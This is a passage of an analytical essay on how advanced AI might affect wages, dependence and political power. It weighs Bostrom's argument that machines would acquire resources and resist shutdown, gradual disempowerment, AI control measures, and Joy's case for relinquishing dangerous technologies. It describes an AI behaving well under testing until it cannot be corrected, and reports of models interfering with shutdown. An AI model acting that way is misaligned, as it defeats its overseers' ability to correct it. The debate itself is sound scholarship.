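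Restrepo, who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, expects average wages to be higher in such a world than before it, far from what Moravec predicted. But his model leaves out much of what worried Moravec. It has no fixed stock of land, and it assumes that the supply of energy for machines' physical work grows with computing power. In their *Discussion* (2025), Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian point out that Restrepo's results would hold only if AI could also replace inputs such as materials, space and energy. They are also not convinced that workers would gain.

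Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh reach a gloomier result in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). In their model, wages may rise forever if there are always harder tasks that only people can do. If machines can do everything that people can, wages collapse, and they may fall before then if automation outpaces investment. A scarce input that nobody can make more of, such as land, would deepen the fall, so on this point their model supports Moravec.

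All of this could happen slowly. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that human labour will remain cheaper for decades in many visual tasks that computers can already do, even if the cost of automation halves every year. Hardware may also improve more slowly than it once did. But even with a delay, people in the models eventually depend on something other than their wages to survive.

### Taxes, shares and votes

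Moravec acknowledged that his argument applied to a completely free market, and that no such market exists. Governments collect taxes, and he thought they could use the proceeds of robot labour to support people "in high style", perhaps for a long time.

*The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) describes how people might live on the income from automated industries. A company that replaces its workers with something more efficient still belongs to its shareholders until they sell. Moravec cites a proposal by James Albus, who worked on automation at the US National Bureau of Standards, to give every citizen stock in trusts that own automated industries. Alternatively, governments could tax the robot industries and pay the money out as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. Moravec calls this the "long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race".

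The sums look manageable. The person who earns 2 and needs 3 has to get only 1 more from dividends or a pension. If a robot economy produces 10,000 units and keeping everyone alive costs 300, a tax of 3 per cent pays for it. But people would need a share of the economy rather than a fixed allowance. If output and the price of land both grew tenfold, a tax of 3 per cent would still cover everyone's needs, while pensions fixed at a total of 300 would cover only a tenth of them. Moravec also expected companies to leave places that taxed them too heavily, which would limit what any one community could demand.

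Moravec's argument fails as pure economics, because people who own or can tax the robot industries can pay the higher prices. But this reply makes a political assumption that people will go on controlling the companies and the state. Moravec thought they would, because robots would have no vote and engineers would build a version of corporate law into the companies' software. He expected that robot companies would therefore have no desire to cheat and would join forces against any that broke the law.

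His other predictions make this harder to believe. The same essay predicts that companies competing for customers will understand human psychology well enough to steer people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". Voting to tax these companies would do little good if they can steer the voters. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), which summarises his later book, describes robot corporations that people own "only nominally". Thompson and colleagues have a more ordinary worry, that the shareholders of AI companies could gain overwhelming political power over everyone else.

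### Dependence

The Kaczynski passage that Kurzweil reproduced, and that Joy found so disturbing, describes how people might lose this kind of control. Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people can. Then either people let the machines make their own decisions, or some people keep control of the machines.

Kaczynski thought that nobody could predict what would happen if machines made the decisions. He described how this could come about without people choosing to surrender power or the machines seizing it. People would hand over one decision after another because the machines decided better. As society became more complicated, the decisions needed to keep it running would become too complex for humans to make sensibly. By then people would depend on the machines so completely that switching them off "would amount to suicide".

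If people kept control of the machines, he expected a tiny elite to hold it. He thought an elite already controlled the large systems of his day, but the new one would have better techniques for managing the masses and would no longer need their work. A ruthless elite might exterminate everyone else. A more humane one might use propaganda or other methods to lower the birth rate until the masses died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" might look after everyone's needs, see that each person had a wholesome hobby and treat anyone who was dissatisfied. He wrote that people might be happy under such rulers but would have the status of domestic animals.

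The obvious objection to the scenario in which machines make the decisions is that depending on something does not put it in charge. Everyone in a modern city depends on the people who run the electricity grid, but those people do not rule the city. Dependence gives power to someone who can withhold what others need and who wants something from them. A machine that makes good decisions and wants nothing would not gain power in this way.

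Still, people could lose the ability to govern themselves even if no machine ruled over them. Imagine a city that leaves its water, power and traffic to software for thirty years, while the engineers who understood these systems retire. The residents then vote to close a reservoir, and the software reports that this is impossible. Nobody can tell whether it is impossible or only inconvenient, and nobody dares to switch the software off to find out. The residents have lost a choice they used to have, though "domination" may be too strong a word for this.

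Kaczynski's story about the elite has a different weakness, since he took for granted that a few people must control large systems. Elections, courts and public shareholding exist to prevent such control, and Albus's trusts would be another attempt. Kaczynski's hardest point to answer is that an elite with intelligent machines would no longer need everyone else.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a more careful argument from this idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They observe that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they cannot run without people. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, so it has reason to keep them fairly content. Companies need workers and customers. As AI takes over the work and the thinking, these institutions have less reason to serve people's interests. Elections and consumer choice could continue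 but would have less effect. People's loss of influence in one area would also reduce their influence in others, since wealthy companies that no longer needed workers could use their money to shape politics and culture. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could permanently lose their influence this way, without a sudden takeover.

This resembles Kaczynski's story of drift, but it explains much better why people might not reverse course. The elite are also less secure here than in his account. A minister who insists on understanding every decision will govern more slowly than a rival who leaves decisions to machines, so competition may push even powerful people aside.

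The argument is also a problem for Moravec's pension plan. He offered Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as good examples of life without much need to work, because oil money and foreign labour had given their citizens free health care, schooling and undemanding jobs. But Saudi citizens do not elect their national government, and their comfort depends largely on the goodwill of a ruling family. Many political scientists think that governments funded by oil have less need to answer to their people. Norway, the usual counterexample, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one while growing rich from it. But Norway's government still needs its citizens to work, so its history doesn't show what would happen in a country that didn't need its citizens for anything.

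Retired people are perhaps a better counterexample. In many democracies they have a lot of political influence, though most no longer produce anything for sale. But the working majority supports them partly because it includes their children and expects to retire too. If everyone were retired, there would be no such majority.

Ryan Greenblatt, in an online reply to *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubted this kind of failure was plausible if developers could make each AI system reliably do what its users intended, at little extra cost. People could then ask their AI systems how to protect their interests and have those systems act for them. He worried more that a few people would use AI to grab power, a scenario closer to Kaczynski's story about the elite.

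Good advice may not be enough if following it alone could ruin a company. Suppose every company's AI correctly warns its owners that people will lose control of the economy if all companies replace their human managers. A company that keeps its managers while its competitors replace theirs may go bankrupt, so the owners would need an agreement that bound all of them. Such agreements are possible. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and trustworthy machines might make negotiation and monitoring easier. Greenblatt's objection makes it much less likely that people would lose power without noticing, but it does not show that they would manage to prevent the loss.

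### Seizure

Bostrom gave the best-known argument that a machine might take power deliberately in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). With its conclusion spelled out, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A system of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal.
2. For most final goals, it helps to have more resources, to keep operating and to keep the goal unchanged.
3. A sufficiently intelligent system would recognise this.
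4. So such a system would probably have reason to acquire resources and to resist people who tried to switch it off or change its goal.
5. If it were powerful enough to succeed, it might take control from people.

A machine whose only goal is to prove as many theorems as possible could prove more if it had more computers. It would prove none if someone switched it off, and very few if someone retrained it to write poetry. It could therefore see people as obstacles without hating them.

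Most of the dispute is about whether the fifth step follows from the fourth. A reason to do something can be outweighed. I may have a reason to rob a bank, since I could use the money, but I have much better reasons not to. A machine might judge that taking power was too risky or that cooperating with people would get it more of what it wanted. It might also have a limited goal, such as proving one particular theorem and then stopping, or a goal that included obeying its operators. Most possible goals favour gathering resources, but we can infer little from this about the goals of actual machines, because developers do not choose those goals at random.

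Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers do not really choose an AI system's goals. They train the system by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well, without knowing what goals produce the good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to natural selection. It favoured people who liked sweet, energy-rich food, but their descendants now make sweeteners that contain almost no energy. A superintelligence with a similarly unexpected goal would probably have better uses for the Earth's matter and energy than keeping people alive. The outcome would be much like the one Moravec feared, except that the machine would take resources without having to pay for them.

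The comparison with evolution is suggestive, but developers test their systems and retrain them when something goes wrong, which natural selection could not do. How much this helps depends on whether the tests work. A system that detected it was being tested, and aimed to keep its goal, would have reason to behave well until nobody could correct it. Researchers have reported AI models that interfered with attempts to shut them down or went beyond what their operators had allowed. Such behaviour makes the argument harder to dismiss as fantasy, though it may come from confused instructions or poor training rather than a settled aim to stay in operation.

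### Whether intelligent machines would want power

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, has long argued that intelligence does not come with a wish to dominate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Anthony Zador and LeCun trace that wish to the evolution of social animals, which competed for mates and status, a history that machines do not share. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Steven Pinker similarly warns against confusing intelligence with motivation and denies that intelligent agents must become conquerors.

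They are right that a machine need not have inherited human ambition, but Bostrom's argument does not assume that it has. Builders who pour concrete over an ants' nest have no wish to dominate ants, and the theorem-prover could likewise take over a power station without wishing to dominate people. To answer Bostrom, one has to show that a machine's goals would not favour taking control, whether or not it wanted power.

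Pinker also finds it absurd that a machine could be clever enough to take over the world yet foolish enough to misunderstand what people asked for. This would be a strong objection if the danger were misunderstanding, but a machine might understand what people wanted and not care. A grown man may know what his parents hoped he would become and still choose to do something else.

LeCun's other arguments are about what people could do if some machines turned out to be dangerous. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses AI models to extract his reasoning from an interview and compare it with that of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. LeCun expects people to have AI assistants that screen out manipulation by other machines, much as spam filters screen out unwanted email. He also expects new methods to spread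 too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead, and he points out that earlier technologies prompted countermeasures. Yampolskiy replies that people would get no second attempt after an existential disaster. He argues that guaranteeing safety forever would mean writing the most complex software ever made without a single bug and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more.

Yampolskiy may be right that nobody can give such a guarantee, but nobody can guarantee that there will never be a nuclear war either, and that does not make one certain or even likely. Countermeasures usually come after the first attack, so LeCun's reasons are reassuring only if people survive it. Koçak and colleagues find that the two men agree about the present state of AI and that both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how quickly machines will become more capable and whether people could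 recover from a failure. Measurements of AI progress provide evidence about speed, but much less about recovery.

### Whether institutions would prevent it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people should worry less about how capable machines are and more about how much power the machines have. A very capable system with no access to bank accounts, weapons or other computers can do only limited damage. Companies and governments can give a system only the permissions its task requires, monitor and audit it, and install automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through important institutions over decades, which would leave time to find mistakes. They also think competition can reward caution, and point to self-driving cars, where companies with poor safety records fell behind.

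This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a superintelligence would be all-powerful as soon as someone switched it on. Bostrom's argument shows at most that a machine would have reason to take control, but it would also need the means. Those means would be harder to take from institutions that were watching for the attempt, especially if the institutions had other capable machines to help them.

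But a company that limits its AI to safe permissions gives up some profit, and an army that is cautious with AI may fear an enemy that isn't. Self-driving cars are an encouraging example because crashes are visible and the public can blame the company responsible. A machine that performed well for years while gaining access to more systems would give its owners no such warning. The danger of seizure increases with the dependence that Kaczynski described, because a machine that already runs the power stations and the banks has much less left to seize.

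Institutions can also seize power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a view that the first state or company to build superintelligence could gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Its machines would speed up its AI research, extending its lead, and would then design weapons and cyberattacks that could cheaply disable its rivals' defences. People who hold this view and people who fear that machines will escape control agree on much of the forecast, but differ mainly over whether the operators could keep the machines obedient. If they could, humans would still be in charge, but perhaps very few of them. LeCun expects new methods to spread quickly, which is a reason to doubt that any lead would last. But if AI research became largely automatic, a lead of a few months might be enough. Permissions and cut-offs would then be no protection,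 because the people who controlled them would be using the machines to take power.

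## Bill Joy's case for giving up dangerous technologies

Permissions, audits and cut-offs are ways of controlling a dangerous machine that somebody has already built. Joy wanted people to stop earlier, before they knew how to build it. His essay is long and personal, and he never sets out its argument in order, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics can all produce things that copy themselves, so one accident or attack could grow into a global catastrophe.
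2. Causing such a catastrophe will take knowledge, but no rare materials or large facilities, so individuals and small groups will be able to do it.
3. Companies are developing these technologies for profit and in competition with one another, so they will not stop of their own accord.
4. People can neither escape the danger by leaving the Earth nor build shields against it.
5. So the only realistic protection is relinquishment, which means giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

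The conclusion also depends on whether people could keep to such limits. Joy thought they could, because governments had already given up biological and chemical weapons.

### Copying, knowledge and profit

The first premise rests on arithmetic. If a microscopic machine copies itself every hour, and each copy does the same, there will be more than 16 million machines after a day and about 280 trillion after two. Joy took his worst case from the engineer Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost anything from individual atoms. Drexler warned that artificial bacteria might outcompete real ones and reduce all life on Earth to dust within days. Nanotechnologists called this the "gray goo" problem.

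Joy called the danger in the second premise "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Nuclear weapons had required scarce materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons had usually required large-scale work. Joy thought that a single person with the right knowledge might soon be able to do as much harm. He was thinking of Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist goes insane after his family is murdered and releases a plague in revenge. Joy remarked that people were lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician rather than a molecular biologist.

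Events have partly supported this premise. In 2018 a small Canadian team reported that it had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments ordered by post, for about $100,000. But its members were experienced virologists. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, yet nobody died when it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, because it had used a harmless vaccine strain. Publicly available knowledge is not yet enough, though better tools may reduce the skill an attacker needs.

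The third premise is that companies, which do not profit from publicising the dangers of their own products, were developing Joy's three technologies. Armies and government laboratories, by contrast, had developed the weapons of the twentieth century. Joy also thought that large projects become hard to stop once they are under way. American physicists began work on the atomic bomb because they feared that Hitler would get one. When some of them suggested stopping after Germany surrendered, their director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, argued for going on. Joy suspected that the real reason for continuing was that the first test was so close.

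### Why he ruled out escape and defence

Some of Joy's contemporaries suggested that humanity should spread through the galaxy using probes that would copy themselves as they travelled. Joy asked who would take responsibility for the majority left behind, and he suspected that the danger would follow the colonists. The probes would be self-copying machines, so anyone who could build them could already build what he feared.

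Drexler had proposed a shield against runaway nanotechnology, an immune system for all life on Earth made of tiny machines that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy replied that such a system might develop something like an autoimmune disease and attack the living things it was meant to protect. This is a good objection to Drexler's shield, but Joy extended it to genetic engineering and robotics with much less argument. Vaccines and air filters, for example, can shield people against a plague and are far less dangerous than the plague itself.

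### Relinquishment and its precedents

Joy never listed the research he wanted people to give up. He wrote that if humanity could agree on what it wanted, it might then understand what it should relinquish. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, reported that by that autumn Joy was giving at least one public talk a week on the subject but offered little practical advice beyond relinquishment.

It is harder to verify that people have given up a technology when forbidden work is hard to tell from legitimate work. Nuclear tests release radioactivity that other countries can measure, but a laboratory making a plague may look much like one making a vaccine. Joy therefore expected inspectors to need access to private companies and their computers on an unprecedented scale. He admitted that this would threaten privacy and trade secrets, and suggested new legal protection for intellectual property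 in return. He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, and to report colleagues who broke it, even if they suffered greatly for it.

Joy's "shining example" was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which President Nixon announced in 1969 without asking other countries to do the same. Joy explained that these weapons would take enormous effort to create, but hostile states or terrorists could then copy them easily, so the United States would be safer if it never developed them. International conventions banned biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993.

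The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. A supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, some of whom worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American biologist Matthew Meselson, whose lecture on biological weapons Joy cites, at first found that explanation plausible. He could show that it was false only after the Soviet Union collapsed and his team visited the city. Western governments learned how large the programme was mainly from defectors, the first of whom arrived in 1989.

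This is awkward for Joy, who wanted to extend the verification methods governments had developed for biological weapons. The 1972 convention did not provide for inspectors. Diplomats were still negotiating an inspection system when he wrote, and the United States rejected their draft in 2001. The American example did not persuade the Soviet Union either. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement.

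The Soviet programme does not show that the American decision was a mistake. The United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and a larger American programme would have trained more people to make deadly germs. In 2001 somebody posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people, and the FBI concluded that the sender worked at the army's biodefence laboratory.

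But the Soviet government hid an industry-sized enterprise for well over a decade, and if Joy's second premise is right, future offenders will be able to work on a much smaller scale. As these technologies become easier to misuse, his limits become more necessary but also harder to enforce. If 10,000 laboratories each have a one in 10,000 chance of secretly breaking the rules in a given year, the chance that at least one will do so that year is about 63 per cent.

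The chemical weapons convention is a better precedent because it created a permanent body of inspectors. By 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that member states had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. Syria nevertheless used chemical weapons after it joined. A treaty can survive a breach like that because nerve gas does not copy itself, so a small hidden stock can do only limited harm. A similar breach involving Joy's replicators could do much more harm, because they would multiply.

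These governments also gave up less than Joy wanted people to give up. They renounced weapons but kept studying dangerous germs to defend against them. Their example is therefore better evidence that states can ban particular uses of a science than that they can limit the science itself.

### Narrow limits instead of broad ones

In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) accepted Joy's account of the dangers and often defended it against sceptics, but he denied that the dangers justified giving up whole fields. He argued that nobody could cancel nanotechnology as if it were a single project, because it was the result of countless efforts to make things smaller. Giving up such a field, he said, would mean giving up treatments for cancer and other diseases. It would also drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on it.

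Kurzweil preferred what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, had proposed that nanotechnologists never build anything able to copy itself in a natural environment. Ralph Merkle, another nanotechnologist, had designed a "broadcast architecture" in which a replicator would not contain its own copying instructions but would have to receive them from a secure central computer, so its operators could stop the copying by withholding them. This would protect well against accidents but do little against an attacker, who could leave this safeguard out.

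Kurzweil relied on defences and surveillance to counter attacks, and he cited computer viruses as evidence. People had feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but defences had kept the damage to less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the benefit of computers. One objection is that people learned to stop computer viruses by surviving many of them. Kurzweil answered that people would respond far more intensely to something that could kill on a large scale. The response to Covid-19 was intense, and regulators authorised the first vaccines within a year. But the World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic had caused about 15 million deaths by the end of 2021, and a virus designed to be as deadly as possible could kill more.

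Biologists have since proposed a limit of the kind Kurzweil had in mind. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating "mirror" bacteria. The molecules of these bacteria would be mirror images of those in ordinary life, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. Some of the 38 had worked towards making mirror cells. They asked for an end to research aimed at making the bacteria, but not to most of the related chemistry.

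The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos doubted that people could choose which technologies to give up. Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* quotes his argument that nobody can say even now whether cars have been good for society on balance, so nobody can make such judgements about technologies that do not yet exist. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to judge genetic engineering as a whole, but much less of one for the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria. They did not need to know the total effect of modern biology to see that one product of it might be disastrous.

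### The cost of stopping

The philosopher Max More argued that relinquishment would not work. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (Extropy Institute, 2000), he wrote that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such large medical, economic and military benefits. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and comparatively easy to detect. If only responsible people gave up the technologies, irresponsible people would get ahead. More therefore wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster so that they would have the best defences. He also objected, without developing the point, that forcing everyone to comply would turn a utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia".

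Joy's own account of verification makes that fear reasonable. To find one dangerous experiment among thousands of ordinary laboratories, inspectors would have to know a great deal about what everyone was doing, and a government could use the same powers against its critics.

More also complained that Joy had ignored the deaths that giving up these technologies would allow. Extropy Institute's founders hoped that the technologies Joy feared would end death from ageing and disease. About 60 million people die each year. On the very generous assumption that these technologies would prevent every death, a ten-year delay would allow roughly 600 million deaths, equal to 7.5 per cent of the eight billion people now alive, and a permanent ban would allow far more. Even if we count only people now alive, the delay would be worth it if it reduced the risk of human extinction by more than 7.5 percentage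 points. A reduction of that size is not absurd, since Joy cites the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk is at least 30 per cent.

Max More would reject the calculation, because he thought partial relinquishment would increase the risk of disaster. He also said that survival alone was not enough for him and that he might oppose relinquishment even if it made survival more likely. Few people other than transhumanists would agree with this second point, but his doubts about whether relinquishment would work do not depend on it.

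### Whether society already has brakes

Joy wrote that people were entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, replied that he saw no brakes because he was looking only at the technology. John Seely Brown was chief scientist at Xerox, and Paul Duguid studied the social side of technology at Berkeley. They recalled that in the 1950s enthusiasts had expected a small nuclear power plant in every home. Protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbours had slowed nuclear power to a crawl, and seemed to be doing the same to genetically modified crops. Brown and Duguid were disputing the third premise, that commercial competition will carry the technologies forward unless people deliberately give them up.

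The nuclear example supports them, but much of the opposition to nuclear power followed the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and Joy argued that people could not risk even one accident with a replicator. The crops have turned out to be a poor example, because farmers increased their plantings from about 44 million hectares in 2000 to about 190 million in 2019.

Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, also attacked the first premise. They argued that anything that copies itself needs a suitable environment, and that people can change the environment, as they did when they built sewers and began to wash their hands. Merkle told them that artificial replicators worked only in carefully controlled conditions and were not robust enough to survive elsewhere. This is a good reason to doubt that a simple laboratory accident could start gray goo. It is a weaker reply to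 the fear of an engineered plague, because the human body is already a suitable environment for a virus.

Brown and Duguid also worried about the harm that false alarms can do. In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that population would grow much faster than the food supply. By his reckoning, there would be 256 times as many people by 2000 but only nine times as much food. The population grew about sixfold and the food supply kept up, but his argument had helped to justify harsh treatment of the English poor. Brown and Duguid feared that exaggerating the new dangers might similarly make civil liberties look like a luxury. In their earlier reply, they had also credited Malthus's warning with helping to prevent the future he predicted, which, if true, is a reason to listen to Joy.

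### His forecasts

Joy thought it quite likely that scientists would make the breakthrough to assemblers by 2020, but they did not. Pethokoukis observes in *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later* that such machines are still science fiction, and that nanotechnology has mostly become a branch of materials science, with products such as waterproof fabrics and scratch-resistant coatings. He suggests that fears like Joy's may have discouraged the American government from funding Drexler's more ambitious programme. That is possible, but the Nobel prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that assemblers of Drexler's kind could not work, which may be a simpler explanation for why nobody has built them.

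Joy also expected circuits made of single molecules to become enormously profitable by about 2010, but computers still run on silicon. He was closer on computing power. He predicted that by 2030 ordinary machines would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which would require power to double every 18 months for 30 years. A good graphics processor of 2025 performs about 100 trillion ordinary calculations a second, tens of thousands of times as many as a home computer could in 2000.

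Joy expected intelligent robots by 2030, which is still more than three years away, but machines can already do much of the intellectual work he had in mind. He thought it would be "only a small step" from an intelligent robot to a robot species, able to make improved copies of itself. For a physical robot this is a very large step, because it would need mines, refineries and chip factories, or people willing to supply it. Software is easier to copy, since anyone who has an AI model's files can duplicate them, though each copy needs suitable chips to run on. Joy was right to worry about machines that copy themselves, though the danger probably won't come from physical robots as he expected.

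His critics' forecasts have also aged badly. In 2000, Brown and Duguid wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from building a machine that could learn or use language as well as a five-year-old. Current language models can discuss law or chemistry in dozens of languages. At a robotics conference in 2000, experts collectively rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings as zero on a scale from zero to five.

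Joy seems to have become less gloomy. When he left Sun in 2003, he was still worried about a technological catastrophe, according to Wired's *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*. Singularity Weblog's *Bill Joy At TED* describes a later talk as more even-handed, with the message that people cannot pick the future but can steer it. More recently, he gave a lecture at Berkeley on computing from 1975 to 2025 "and beyond", including the future of AI. Lifeboat Foundation's notice for the lecture, *50 Years of Advancements*, lists him as an investor in the AI company Nodra AI and its unpaid adviser. His involvement in AI is compatible with wanting to limit the most dangerous research, but it would be surprising if he wanted to give up the whole field.

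### Stopping superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported building it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, signed the statement. Its demand is narrower than Joy's, since it would leave other AI research alone, and it includes conditions for lifting the ban. But the statement is only a few lines long, and leaves open who would enforce the ban and how anyone would know in advance that a project would produce a superintelligence.

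Yudkowsky and Soares come closer to Joy's position in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want an international treaty under which nobody could own more than a handful of the most advanced chips (they suggest eight) without monitoring. They would also make it illegal to publish research on more powerful and efficient AI methods, which is the kind of limit on the pursuit of knowledge that Joy had in mind.

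Their emphasis on chips shows how frontier AI differs from the technologies in Joy's second premise. Joy contrasted ideas, which people can copy freely, with uranium, which they have to mine and refine. The most capable AI models need physical resources that are hard to get, as well as ideas. Developers train them on many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Inspectors would find such a building far more easily than a laboratory secretly making a plague.

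The advantage may not last. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, and better methods cut that number by two-thirds each year. After five years it would take about 400 chips, which would fit in an ordinary office building. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares want to restrict research as well as chips. Inspectors would also face the problem Joy described, because the chips that train a forbidden model can also forecast the weather or design medicines. Inspectors would therefore have to find out what the chips were computing as well as where they were.

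Other proposals are more like Kurzweil's. In an interview reported in Mint's *'Token tax' on AI*, Bill Gates called for mandatory assessments of AI systems that could help design biological weapons, and for international agreements to monitor and restrict systems that terrorists might use for this. He would restrict a use of AI that nearly everyone regards as evil, but let companies keep building more intelligent machines. His measures would help guard against the plague Joy feared, but they would not prevent machines from outbidding or overruling people.

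Laboratories can also stop voluntarily. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. A voluntary pause needs no treaty and can begin immediately. But the company that pauses also decides what counts as too dangerous and when to start again. More's warning about disarming the responsible applies too, since less cautious rivals can use the time to catch up.

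Rivals might agree to pause together if each could check on the others, but for now they mostly have to trust what the others say. Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in 2026, but METR could check the company's own pace only because Anthropic gave it access. A competitor deciding whether to stop would want inspectors whom no company could refuse.

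## Enhancement and merging with machines as ways to keep pace

Many transhumanists would rather enhance people than slow the development of machines. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil predicts that microscopic devices will connect people's brains to outside computers in the 2030s, and that this will make people a million times as intelligent by 2045. Elon Musk co-founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, with a similar hope. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, summarise his argument that, as AI improves, people will become obsolete unless they radically augment themselves by merging with it.

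Enhancement or merging would let humans keep pace with machines only if some method raised human abilities roughly as far and as fast as machines improve, and the person survived the process. Drugs and genetic methods are much too weak or too slow. A merged being might keep up, but probably only because of its machine part. Uploading could in principle give a human mind the speed of a computer, but it raises the most serious doubts about whether the person would survive.

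### Drugs, embryos and genes

Drugs are the easiest method to judge because so many healthy people have tried them. In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues combined trials of three stimulants in healthy adults. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved performance on mental tests by about 0.21 standard deviations and modafinil by 0.12, while amphetamine made no clear difference. On the usual IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, a gain of 0.21 would be worth about three points if it applied to intelligence as a whole, which these trials did not measure.

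Stimulants may not help with harder problems. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 healthy adults stimulants or a placebo and asked them to choose the most valuable set of objects that would fit in a knapsack. On the drugs, people worked longer and tried more combinations, but they chose their moves less well and did not find the best answer more often. Creatine, a food supplement, also looks less promising than it once did. *SRG 4*, notes and comments from an online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, reports that the independent researcher Gwern Branwen would not have been surprised by a gain of 3 IQ points. When Julia Sandkühler and colleagues tested creatine on 123 people, they found a gain of 1 to 2.5 points, which could have been due to chance.

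Embryo selection may do more, though only for people not yet born. Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from. A laboratory can take a few cells from each embryo, read its DNA and add up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. The total, called a polygenic score, estimates how the resulting child would compare with its siblings. Choosing the embryo with the highest score, instead of one at random, gives an average gain in predicted IQ of *i* × *s*. The standard deviation of predicted IQ among embryos from the same parents is *s*, and *i* is the number of standard deviations by which the highest-scoring embryo exceeds the mean, on average. The value of *i* is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

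Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, took *s* to be 7.5 points, which gives a gain of about 11.5 points for the best of ten embryos and 19 for the best of a hundred. This assumed much better knowledge of the genes than anyone had at the time. Even so, they thought selection alone would probably not have drastic effects within 50 years.

Estimates based on actual scores have been lower. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), a 2019 study in *Cell* put the gain at about 2.5 points with five embryos and 3 with ten. In September 2026 the American startup Nucleus Genomics advertised a score that could "optimize" an embryo's DNA for 14 points. That figure is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Parents who didn't use the test would on average get an average embryo, so the gain implied by the company's claim is about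 7 points with ten embryos, half the advertised figure, and 5 with five.

Nucleus estimates that its score explains about 19 per cent of the variance in ability between siblings. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), a paper from its competitor Herasight, reports a correlation of about 0.45 within families, which corresponds to about 20 per cent. The two estimates are close, but both companies sell embryo tests, and both raised their figures by correcting for the inaccuracy of short intelligence tests. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, an essay by a geneticist, makes no such correction and estimates that choosing among ten embryos with even the best possible score of this kind would gain only 6 points. It adds that a person's results on tests taken a month apart differ by 8 points on average.

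The American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately identify the smartest embryo, and Nucleus said it would appeal. ASRM (2025), the American professional body for fertility medicine, concluded that polygenic screening was not ready for clinical use, even when screening for disease.

Real patients would also gain less than the formula suggests, because many have fewer than ten embryos and the best one may not survive. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* calculates that selecting with a score from 2016 would have gained about 3 points from ten embryos in theory, but only 0.4 and 0.7 points in two groups of actual IVF patients. If Nucleus's figures are right, *s* is about 4.6 points, and going from ten embryos to a thousand would only raise the gain from 7 points to 15. Such gains would be moderate enhancement in Agar's sense for nearly all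 children.

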